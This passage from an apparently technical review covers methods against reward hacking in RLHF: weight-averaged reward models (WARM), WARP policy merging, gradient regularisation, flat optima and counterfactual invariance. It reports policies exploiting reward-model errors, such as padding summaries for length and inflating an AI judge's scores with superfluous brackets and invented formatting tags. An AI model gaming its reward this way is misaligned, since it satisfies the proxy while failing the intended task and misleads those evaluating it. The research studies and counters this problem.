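Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and compared the averaged network with the ensemble. The averaged network matched the wrong labels less often than the ensemble did, so it had memorised fewer of them. It was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training examples, about equal or better on held-out examples of the same kind, and better on summaries from other language models.

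They explain this with a simplified model, adapted from an earlier analysis of ensembles. Each input has a correct label $y$, either +1 or −1, and several features. Feature $j$ appears in the input as a vector $x_j$ close to $y z_j$, and the vectors $z_j$ of different features are orthogonal, so their products are zero. A training run learns to use feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Write $f_j = 1$ if it does and $f_j = 0$ if it does not. The network has two layers. The first passes on the features the run has learned, $\sum_j f_j x_j$, and the second multiplies the result by the best weights for those features, $\sum_j f_j z_j$. Because the vectors are orthogonal, only matching terms survive, and the output of one run is

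$$r(x) \approx y \sum_j f_j^2\,|z_j|^2 = y \sum_j f_j\,|z_j|^2.$$

An ensemble averages this output over runs. With many runs, the average of $f_j$ approaches $p_j$, so

$$r_{\text{ENS}}(x) \approx y \sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2.$$

Weight averaging averages each layer before multiplying. The first layer then passes on each feature at strength $p_j$, and the second layer has weights $p_j z_j$. Their product is

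$$r_{\text{WA}}(x) \approx y \sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2.$$

For example, 90% of runs might learn a feature such as how much of the post a summary covers, while 20% learn one such as a turn of phrase that happened to appear in several preferred summaries. If the two feature vectors have the same length, an ensemble gives the first feature 4.5 times the weight of the second. Weight averaging gives it about 20 times the weight (0.81 to 0.04).

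These figures assume a very large number of runs. If $K$ of $M$ runs learn a feature, its weight in the averaged network is $(K/M)^2$, which on average equals $p^2 + p(1-p)/M$. The extra term $p(1-p)/M$ raises the weight of rare features proportionally more, so the effect is weaker with few runs.

| Method | Average weight at p = 0.9 | Average weight at p = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembling, any number of runs | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
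| Weight averaging, 2 runs | 0.855 | 0.12 | 7.1 |
| Weight averaging, 6 runs | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12.4 |
| Weight averaging, many runs | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20.3 |

The weight is $p^2$ because the network has two layers. Ramé and colleagues suggest that a network with $L$ layers would weight a feature by $p^L$, which for three layers would raise the last ratio to about 91. Such a large difference is hard to reconcile with their finding that the two methods perform almost identically on clean data. Where a network's score is nearly linear in its parameters, both methods weight a feature by $p$. The higher powers matter only if the runs have moved far enough apart for the linear approximation to fail, and if they move too far, linear mode connectivity may fail as well. The derivation is therefore more useful for explaining the direction of the effect than for predicting its size.

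The assumption that features are orthogonal is also doubtful for text. Longer summaries tend to cover more, so a network's representations of length and coverage probably overlap. If the second layer keeps the same form and runs learn the features independently, the overlap adds a term proportional to $p_1 p_2$ that is the same for both methods, so the choice of method matters less as the overlap grows.

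The main difficulty for domain generalisation is that $p$ measures how easily a run learns a feature, and an easy feature may be a bad one. If every run learns to reward length, as the reward model in the earlier summary example did, then $p = 1$ and averaging does not reduce the weight on length. If 90% of runs learn to reward coverage, the weight on length relative to coverage rises from 1.11 in an ensemble to 1.23 after weight averaging. Averaging also shrinks the weight on valid features that are hard to learn. If only a fifth of runs learn to check a summary's facts against the post, the weight on factual accuracy falls from 0.2 in an ensemble to 0.04 after weight averaging.

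Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce a preference for length that its member models share, and they suggest invariance penalties as a possible remedy. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that a bias correlated with quality in the preference data survived weight averaging and appeared in every response after reinforcement learning.

Ramé and colleagues nevertheless compare their result with research on invariance, because weight averaging keeps what is invariant across runs. Invariance across domains is a different property. All the runs in WARM train on the same pooled comparisons, so a pattern that holds only for Reddit posts can appear in every run if Reddit supplies most of the data. The analogy would be closer if each member trained on a different domain. Suppose one reward model trains on Reddit posts, one on news and one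 on hospital handover notes. If all three learn to reward coverage but only the first two learn to reward length, the weight-averaged model would reward length 0.44 times as strongly as coverage, compared with 0.67 times in an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues propose a similar approach, training members on data from different groups of labellers, but do not test it.

### The summarisation experiments

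Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on the Reddit posts and summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. A large version of PaLM, a Google language model, supplied the preference labels after reasoning about each pair. The reward models were much smaller versions of PaLM. The test set contained 92,000 comparisons of summaries by other language models, some only pre-trained and others also trained with RLHF. These comparisons test a response shift, since the kind of post stays the same.

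Averaging improved accuracy only slightly. For the pairs of reward models that the team interpolated, accuracy on the test set stayed between about 75.8% and 76.5%, so averaging two models gained less than one percentage point. Averaging up to ten left accuracy below 77%. These figures may also be slightly too high, because the team ranked its ten reward models by accuracy on this same test set and averaged the best two or the best six. Starting from the worst models gave lower accuracy. A developer with no data from the new distribution could not select models this way, but the single reward models used for comparison were also the best two of the ten.

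Swapping 25% of the training labels lowered accuracy on the test set to about 71%. In the main example, averaging two reward models recovered less than one of the five lost points. Randomly swapped labels are a favourable case for the method, because each run memorises them somewhat differently. If tired labellers consistently favour longer summaries, however, every run can learn the same mistake. The result supports using weight averaging against chance errors, such as a poor response that won its only comparison, but provides little evidence that it helps with consistent ones.

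The effect on selected and trained outputs was larger. In best-of-N sampling, the team used a larger PaLM reward model with different pre-training as the gold reward. By this measure, WARM selected better summaries than either of the two best single reward models or an ensemble of the two, and averaging six reward models worked better than averaging two. With summaries from a second language model, T5, the results kept improving up to N = 1,000. In this test, the second most accurate reward model chose better summaries than the most accurate one, another sign that small differences in accuracy are a poor guide to performance under optimisation.

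The team ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a simpler algorithm than PPO. Gold reward rose and then collapsed with every type of reward model, but with WARM it peaked higher and collapsed later. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse further without raising the peak, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. The best KL penalty for WARM was weaker than for a single reward model, which is consistent with WARM's reward staying useful further from the starting model.

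In the WARM paper's best-known result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps on the weight average of six reward models beat one trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the same large PaLM model that had labelled the training data, prompted in the same way. The win rate therefore measures how well each policy satisfies the labeller whose preferences the reward models learned. The same judge preferred the WARM policy to its starting model in 99.8% of comparisons. Human readers might well be less unanimous, since they agree with one another less than three quarters of the time.

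Still, the figure is evidence of a better policy as judged by the labeller, whose preferences the reward models were trained to predict. A gain of less than one percentage point in the reward model's accuracy can apparently produce a policy the labeller clearly prefers. This fits the earlier example in which a few large errors barely affected accuracy but determined the outcome of optimisation.

The comparison with ensembles is less complete. Ramé and colleagues compared averages of two, six and ten models with ensembles of only two, because ensembles take more resources to run. The average of two did better than the ensemble of two in reinforcement learning, and that comparison is fair. Whether an ensemble of six would match an average of six remains open, and a developer with the resources to run either needs to know.

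### Averaging across rounds of feedback

Wolf and colleagues tested weight averaging in iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. They ran four rounds, each covering 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a 52,000-instruction dataset for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. The team repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, so these results depend less on chance than most in this field.

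Repeating the procedure itself reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth, the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed, and gold reward stayed positive even at high KL as long as each round's policy started from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

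By the fourth round, a developer has four sets of comparisons and four reward models, and must decide how to use them. Wolf and colleagues compared using the latest reward model alone, taking the mean or minimum of all the reward models' scores, and averaging their weights. With the smaller reward models, weight averaging did about as well as the ensemble, except for some difference at moderate KL, and neither clearly improved on the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, the ensemble and especially the minimum rule gained the most and came close to the best method.

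That method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and trained one new reward model on them. Its advantage was largest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. In domain-generalisation terms, each round's responses form a domain and pooling them is ordinary training, so this result resembles the one from DomainBed. A drawback of pooling is that the training set grows with every round. Pooling also benefits from the policy's own responses, but so did all the other methods in this comparison.

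The result does not refute the summarisation experiments, because the settings differ. WARM averages reward models trained on the same comparisons, whereas Wolf and colleagues averaged models trained on different rounds, and the older models had seen only responses from earlier, less optimised policies. Giving those models equal weight may dilute what the latest one has learned. Their reward models were also very small and started with randomly initialised output layers, whereas WARM uses one shared, trained layer to keep its models connected. The study is good evidence against averaging old reward models instead of retraining on all the data, but weaker evidence about averaging several runs on the same data.

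Wolf and colleagues also used weight averaging to choose where the policy should start in each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, since a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model did not recover when it received a better one, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Between these options lies interpolation, a step borrowed from WARP, a method for averaging policies. Round $k$ starts from

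$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1},$$

where the symbols stand for the networks' parameters and $\eta$ sets how far to move from the previous starting point towards the trained policy. Interpolated policies improved steadily from round to round but did not catch up with those restarted from the original model, and interpolation could not rescue the runs with the worst overoptimisation. It worked better with the larger reward models. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might catch up after more rounds.

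### Other tests of WARM

Most other tests come from papers that propose a rival method and use WARM as a baseline. Researchers had less reason to tune WARM well in these tests, and some changed it. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) reports that WARM raised average accuracy over six preference datasets by 0.2 to 1.2 points for four language models. These gains are close to those in the original paper, but Xue averaged three checkpoints from a single run, the version that Ramé and colleagues had found inferior. Adding an instruction stating what the reward model should judge helped much more, raising accuracy on one dataset from 64.3% to 73.0%.

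*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) indirectly provides the comparison with larger ensembles that the original study lacks. It trained policies of 8 billion parameters on an average of six reward models and on ensembles of five. GPT-4 compared each policy with one trained by the paper's own method, which limits a change in the policy's last layer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that this method won minus the percentage it lost, so a lower number means that the policy compared with it did better.

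| Opponent's reward | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean score | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 |

WARM did better than the plain mean on all four sets of prompts. Against each of the two cautious rules it did better on two sets and worse on two, and its average was almost the same as theirs. This suggests that weight averaging can replace a good ensemble using less compute, but has no other clear advantage. Comparing the policies directly could give a different order, because these results only measure how often each policy beat a common opponent. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) contains similar tables, in which policies trained with that paper's methods beat WARM on every set of prompts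 shown.

The clearest support for WARM outside the original paper comes from Fu and colleagues. They averaged the weights of five 2-billion-parameter reward models, trained with different learning rates and random seeds, and used the averaged model in the same PPO setup where a policy trained on a single reward model had collapsed. After correction for length, the WARM policy beat the starting model in 60.7% of comparisons, and its responses were only about 19% longer. The judge was the language model DeepSeek-V3, which had not produced the preference labels, so this result avoids the main weakness of the 79.4% figure. Five of the other seven remedies they tested, including one designed to remove the preference for length, did not prevent the collapse.

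Fu and colleagues did not test an ensemble. Two methods that used only one reward model did better than WARM. Rescaling the reward model's scores to between 0 and 1 gave a win rate of 67.0%, and the paper's own method, which passes the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score through the function σ, reached 70.8%. Bounding the reward was not enough alone, since the policy still collapsed when the team clipped scores to within one standard deviation of their running average. But the two better methods compress all scores into a range of one point, and weight averaging may also have worked partly by making differences in reward smaller. In the simplified model, replacing $p$ with $p^2$ shrinks every feature's contribution and changes the ratios between them, and smaller differences in reward have the same effect on the policy as a stronger KL penalty.

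## Averaging the policy's weights and seeking flat optima

WARM changes the reward and leaves the policy's training as it was. A developer can instead keep one reward model, errors included, and average the weights of several policies. The reward model still scores padded summaries too highly, so averaging can only limit how far the policy goes in producing them. Averaging policies from different training runs dilutes an exploit that only one run found, and mixing in the starting model's weights weakens every exploit.

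Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) combined three kinds of policy averaging in *WARP* ("weight averaged rewarded policies"). They aimed for a higher reward at a given KL divergence from the starting model, because they treat KL divergence as a sign of how much a model has forgotten from pre-training.

### The three stages of WARP

The first stage changes the KL penalty. Standard RLHF penalises distance from the starting model throughout training. WARP penalises distance from an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights, which the training code updates after every step:

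$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta, \qquad \mu = 0.01.$$

Early in training, this moving-average anchor is close to the starting model, so the penalty works as usual. Later, the anchor follows the policy, trailing it by about 100 steps' worth of movement if the policy moves at a steady pace. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, but no longer limits how far it can get from the starting model.

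In the second stage, the developer trains several policies separately, each with its own anchor, and merges them. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts. Write $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the changes that two runs made to the weights. Plain averaging would add half of each change to the starting weights. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which for an equal mix gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin(\Omega/2)}{\sin\Omega}\,(\delta_1 + \delta_2),$$

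where $\Omega$ is the angle between the two changes, calculated separately for each layer. Ramé and colleagues found angles of about 90°, compared with 40° to 80° in earlier work on supervised fine-tuning. At 90° the coefficient is 0.71 instead of 0.5. The merged change is then as large as each of the originals, whereas plain averaging would make it 29% smaller. In their tests, spherical interpolation raised the reward above that of both policies at a slightly higher KL divergence, while plain averaging mainly lowered the KL divergence.

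The larger coefficient is a drawback if the reward model is wrong. Suppose both runs learned to write longer answers, so that $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ share a component. Plain averaging leaves this component at its original strength, while spherical interpolation at 90° multiplies it by 1.41. A component that only one run learned keeps 0.5 of its strength under plain averaging and 0.71 under spherical interpolation. Merging therefore weakens exploits learned in only one run, but spherical interpolation can strengthen an exploit learned in every run.

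The third stage interpolates back towards the starting weights:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}.$$

As $\eta$ decreases, KL divergence falls at least proportionally, but reward falls less than proportionally. For example, if the merged policy has gained one point of reward at a KL divergence of 100, the policy at $\eta = 0.5$ keeps more than half of that gain at a KL divergence of 50 or less. The procedure can then restart from an interpolated policy, usually the one with $\eta = 0.3$.

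Interpolating towards the starting weights can also undo other side effects of training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the weights of pre-trained models with those of their released, further-trained versions, then measured accuracy and calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. On a set of difficult science questions, the pre-trained version of one 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.5% and the further-trained version 29.1%. A mixture with 70% of the weight on the further-trained version scored 33.0%, with a calibration error of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the further-trained version alone. The study did not examine reward hacking. It also found that toxicity increased towards the pre-trained end, so interpolation also weakens changes that developers want.

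### Whether a better reward–KL curve means a smaller gap

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B, a Google language model, with conversation prompts and a simpler algorithm than PPO. With no KL penalty, the policy reached a KL divergence of 200 after about 1,000 steps. With a fixed anchor, reward levelled off at −0.62 for β = 0.1 and at −0.46 for β = 0.01. With a moving-average anchor and β = 0.1, reward rose above both levels. Merging up to five policies and interpolating gave more reward at each KL divergence than the individual runs. Each of five iterations of the whole procedure improved the curve of reward against KL divergence, though by less each time.

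All these rewards come from the reward model used to train the policies. No larger model was available to provide a gold reward, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the one they used is accurate only at low KL divergence.

A higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence means a larger proxy-reward gap, unless the true reward rises by at least as much. Suppose a new method raises proxy reward from 2.0 to 2.5 at a KL divergence of 50, and true reward from 1.5 to 1.8. The policy is better, but the gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.7. If true reward had stayed at 1.5, the whole increase in proxy reward would be reward-model error, and the curve of proxy reward against KL divergence would look the same.

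Theory supports the same conclusion. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives the best possible reward–KL curve, and it exploits the proxy's errors as fully as the parts that are right. A method that gets closer to this curve uses less KL divergence on changes that don't increase the proxy reward. This is useful if the reward model is accurate, but the method can't distinguish true reward from the proxy's errors.

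The WARP experiments also include more informative measurements, which compare the policies with open models from the French company Mistral. A policy earned 1.5 points for a much better answer, 1 for a better one and 0.5 for a slightly better one. The paper does not name the judge, though it cites work on AI judges when describing the comparison. Against one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average score was 0.16 with the moving-average anchor alone, 0.23 after one iteration of WARP, 0.26 after three and 0.24 after five. The proxy reward was still improving when these scores stalled. That resembles the start of a rise-and-fall curve, although differences of 0.02 may well be noise.

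At the same KL divergence, the third iteration's answers were also longer than the first's, as one would expect if merging strengthens an exploit that all runs share. Subtracting a small length penalty from the reward fixed this. Merging a policy trained with the penalty and one trained without it also shortened the answers, and improved the reward–KL curve. Varying the rewards may therefore help more than varying the order of the prompts, but here the designers already knew that length was the problem.

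On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, WARP scored 66.8% and the official Gemma release scored 55.6%. These scores do not depend on the reward model. However, the official release was trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. Wolf and colleagues did use a gold reward, and their interpolated policies never matched policies restarted from the original model.

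A newer method averages past policies to stabilise iterated DPO. Each round normally uses the previous round's policy as the reference model, so that policy's mistakes carry over. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of all the policies so far, with weights learned from preference data. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model with 10% of the labels flipped at random, the policy after three rounds beat the starting model in 68.4% of comparisons, against 59.7% for ordinary iterated DPO and 63.7% for an equally weighted average. Gold reward was also higher, although the same gold model had labelled the data for the later rounds. With no flipped labels, the win rate still rose from 63.9% to 70.8%, so most of the benefit does not come from resisting label noise. The noise was also purely random, so the test provides little evidence about how the method handles a consistent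 bias.

### Flat optima

Averaging may also work by moving a network to a flatter part of the loss surface. An optimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss. A common measure of its opposite, sharpness, is the largest increase in loss within a distance $\rho$:

$$\text{Sharp}_\rho(\theta) = \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon) - \mathcal{L}(\theta)\big].$$

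For a network with one parameter and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, the sharpness at the optimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\rho^2$. With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.005 for h = 1 and 0.5 for h = 100.

Cha and colleagues connected flatness with domain generalisation in *SWAD* (2021), the weight-averaging method that beat ordinary training in the image comparisons above. The intuition is that a new domain has a similar loss surface with its optimum somewhere else. If the one-parameter bowl moves sideways by 0.1, the loss of a network trained on the old domain rises by 0.005 in the flat case and 0.5 in the sharp one. Nobody knows in advance which way the optimum will move, so it helps if the loss is low in every direction. Flatness helps only while the shift is small compared with the flat region, since a shift of 1 raises the loss by 0.5 even with h = 1.

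SWAD averages the weights from many steps of a single run. Noisy training steps move the network around a basin of low loss, and the average of the points it visits tends to lie nearer the middle. If the basin has a broad floor and steep walls, the middle is flatter.

Sharpness-aware minimisation finds flat optima directly, by minimising the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters. At each step the training code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes a second gradient there, and applies this second gradient to the original parameters. In a sharp valley the second gradient is large, so the update moves the parameters out of the valley.

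When the network is a policy, the loss is the negative of the proxy reward, so a flat optimum is a policy whose *proxy* reward barely changes when its weights change slightly. Any conclusion about the gap needs a further argument that connects flatness with the true reward.

### From flatness to reward accuracy

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide one. An earlier title was *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the weaker verb fits the results better. Their argument has three steps:

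1. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flat maxima of the proxy reward.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. Similar responses have similar true rewards, so the proxy must be wrong wherever it gives them very different scores.

The last step has an exact form. Assume that the true rewards of two responses no more than a distance $\delta$ apart differ by at most $L\delta$. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy are this close and yet differ in proxy reward by more than $K$, where $K > L\delta$. Then the Bradley–Terry loss of the proxy on the policy's responses exceeds that of the true reward by at least

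$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P.$$

With $L\delta = 0.5$ and $K = 3$, every percentage point of such pairs adds at least 0.002 to the loss.

The proof of the second step assumes a policy that chooses points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise. Language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring how much the texts differ in meaning. They also concede that the true reward may change abruptly in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

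The algorithm, gradient regularisation, is simple. The training code samples responses and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss. It then moves the parameters by $\varepsilon g$, with ε = 0.001, and computes a new gradient $g'$ on the same responses. Finally it restores the original parameters and updates them with

$$g + \gamma\,\frac{g' - g}{\varepsilon}.$$

The fraction approximates the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|^2$, so the update lowers both the loss and the size of its gradient, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. If $\gamma = \varepsilon$, as in the mathematics experiments below, the formula reduces to $g'$, a sharpness-aware step whose uphill move is proportional to the gradient. Computing the extra gradient adds little time. In one experiment it lengthened each policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

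### Results with learned rewards

Ackermann and colleagues began with an indirect method called reference resets. Every 200 steps, the current policy becomes the new reference model for the KL penalty, much as WARP's anchor follows the policy. They tested this on the Reddit summarisation task, where an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the three other policies improved by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the third stayed at about 82%.

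In theory, each round of training in this experiment multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, so five rounds with resets at β = 0.3 should end at the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06. The two reached similar proxy rewards, but gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The proxy-reward gap was therefore smaller, and a weaker KL penalty does not explain the difference. Lowering β gradually while keeping the original reference model also helped, but less than resets did.

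The team attributes the difference to flatness. Late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the size of the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses all fell together. This is a correlation within training runs, and the loss can fall without better rankings if the policy's responses get more similar scores. A wrongly ranked pair adds 3.05 to the loss if the scores differ by 3 points, but 0.97 if they differ by half a point.

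The main test of gradient regularisation used AlpacaFarm instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge preferred to a reference response.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
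| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, had also labelled the training comparisons, so these figures have the same weakness as WARM's 79.4% win rate. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times for the middle size. Gradient regularisation won with the two less accurate reward models, and reference resets won with the most accurate one.

The evidence for gradient regularisation from the gold reward model is mixed. Strong regularisation reduced the reward model's loss on the policy's summaries to below its value at the start of training, which neither resets nor a KL penalty achieved. But in tests of design choices with the 1-billion-parameter policy, gradient regularisation's best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% for resets on the same task. These were single runs and their settings may have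 differed, so they do not establish that the method is worse. However, its advantage on AlpacaFarm remains unconfirmed by an independent gold reward.

### Results with verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer instead of predicting a preference, so the true accuracy is known. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. In one, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. Both rewards added points for following a format. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

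| Method | Program, 0.5 billion parameters | Program, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 0.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The results with the AI judge are the best evidence for the method because they include a clear case of reward hacking. Without regularisation, the smaller policy learned to inflate the judge's scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. Gradient regularisation prevented the worst of this, but the same policy still solved only 41.0% of problems with the weak judge, compared with 56.2% with the program. The comparison with the KL penalty is less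 secure than the one with no regularisation because the team did not tune the penalty for these tasks.

The program's fault was that it gave up to 3 points for format but only up to 2 for a correct answer. The unregularised policy concentrated on the format, which is easier to learn, while the regularised policy followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, address a different issue. Training with verifiable rewards often makes a policy more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less varied, so with many attempts it may solve fewer problems than the model it started from. They apply sharpness-aware minimisation periodically, for instance every five or ten training steps. They describe this as its first use in language-model post-training, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct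 Preference Optimization* (2026) had applied it to DPO seven months earlier.

The main measure is the share of problems that a policy solves at least once in 256 attempts. Across five sets of mathematics problems, this share rose from 64.8% to 67.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while accuracy at the first attempt fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. The confidence intervals overlap, but the average share solved within 256 attempts also rose with two other training algorithms and with a second model. The policy lost the ability to solve 2.8% of the problems instead of 6.3%. Its optimum was also much flatter. Random changes to the weights increased the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.44 after ordinary training.

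These experiments measure reasoning performance, not reward hacking. The reward checks the final answer, so it is close to the intended objective and leaves little gap to reduce. The theory would not carry over to a flawed checker either, because Kim and colleagues define a correct response as one that the checker accepts. They give conditions under which their method preserves rare correct responses, but under this definition it could also preserve wrong answers that the checker accepts.

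### Errors too broad to be sharp

The main objection to all these methods is that a policy can sit in a flat region and still exploit an error in the reward. The bound above shows that sharp differences between similar responses imply errors, but a reward without such differences may still be inaccurate.

In the earlier summary example, adding a word changes the score by only 0.05, so similar summaries always get similar scores. But the errors add up to a large one over many words, until the padded summary outscores the better, concise one. A policy that writes the padded version can be at a flat maximum, where small changes to its weights add or remove a few words and hardly affect the reward. Gradient regularisation would then not push the policy away from that maximum.

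Ackermann and colleagues recognise this limitation and warn that if a reward has flat but incorrect maxima, their method could cause reward hacking, and the size of the gradient would be a misleading sign of it. They did not observe this and know of no reward with such maxima. A learned preference for length is a plausible candidate, but their experiments with learned rewards limited responses to 106 tokens, which left little room for padding.

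Flattening the reward itself has the same problem. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators by replacing each image's reward with the lowest reward among similar images. In its experiments, sharper rewards correlated with lower human preference (−0.80 and −0.67 for two reward models). On text, the method would work well against a formatting trick that scores 10 while slight variations of it score 2, because the trick's reward would fall to 2. But if similar summaries are those with up to five more or fewer filler words, the padded summary drops from 10 to 9.75 and the concise one from 6.25 to 6, so padding still gets a higher reward.

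## Making the reward ignore a feature the designer can name

A designer who already suspects that the reward model favours length can train it to ignore length. Weight averaging cannot remove this preference if every run shares it, and a policy that pads its summaries may be at a flat optimum. Training the reward model to ignore a feature works with a single domain, so a team that has only Reddit comparisons can do it, provided it can measure the feature.

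### What ignoring a feature means

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the requirement exactly. Write $x(z)$ for the text that would have existed if the named feature had taken the value $z$, with all else left fixed. A reward $r$ is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

$$r(x(z)) = r(x(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'.$$

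For length, this means that a 45-word summary must score the same as the summary that would have been written at 120 words. The content of that longer summary depends on why it is longer. If the extra words are padding, an invariant reward gives no credit for padding. If the writer had been allowed 120 words, they might have covered more of the post, and an invariant reward would have to ignore that extra coverage too. Veitch and colleagues give a similar case, in which enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews that readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm must discard this detail, even if it is useful in every domain. The designer therefore has to decide which kind of change the reward should ignore, which in the examples below is padding.

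Ordinary data never contains both a long and a short version of the same response, and creating the missing one is difficult. Most methods therefore use statistical independence instead, which requires long and short responses to have the same distribution of rewards. Anyone with scored responses and their word counts can test this, but it is not the same as requiring a response's reward to stay the same when only its length changes.

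A reward can be independent of length without being invariant to it. Suppose a reward model scores long summaries of news articles 0 and short ones 1, and does the opposite for Reddit posts. If news and Reddit summaries are equally common at each length, half of the long summaries and half of the short ones score 1, so reward and length are independent. But making any long summary short, or any short one long, would change its score. Conversely, a reward for coverage alone is unaffected by padding, but it will still correlate with length if longer summaries usually cover more.

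### Why the condition depends on how the data arose

Under some assumptions, every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy an independence condition. Veitch and colleagues show that this condition depends on the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. For example, the text influences the label when site users vote on whether a product review is helpful, but the label influences the text when a critic writes a review to explain a star rating.

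The feature and the label can also be linked without either causing the other. A common cause can link them, as when books attract both positive reviews and readers who vote generously. Selection can also link them, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and the only horror films with that many are excellent.

| How the data arose | Condition that an invariant predictor satisfies |
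|---|---|
| The label influences the text | Independent of the feature among examples with the same label |
| The text influences the label, and a common cause links feature and label | Independent of the feature overall |
| The text influences the label, selection links feature and label, and the link is purely spurious | Independent of the feature among examples with the same label |

Applying the wrong independence condition can penalise a good reward. Suppose length and accuracy are unrelated across all summaries, and a labeller prefers a summary if it is either accurate or long. The short summaries among the preferred ones must then be accurate, while some of the long ones may not be, so length and accuracy are negatively related within that group. A reward for accuracy alone is therefore independent of length overall, but would be penalised if independence were required within preferred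 summaries.

Veitch and colleagues checked this with BERT, an older language model, on Amazon reviews. In one test, they replaced common words such as "the" with marked versions that carried information about the star rating. Ratings influence the text, so the correct penalty compares reviews with the same rating. With this penalty, swapping the markers changed 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% at best for the overall penalty. Strong versions of the overall penalty also reduced accuracy. In another test, where the model predicted a product's category, the overall penalty made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

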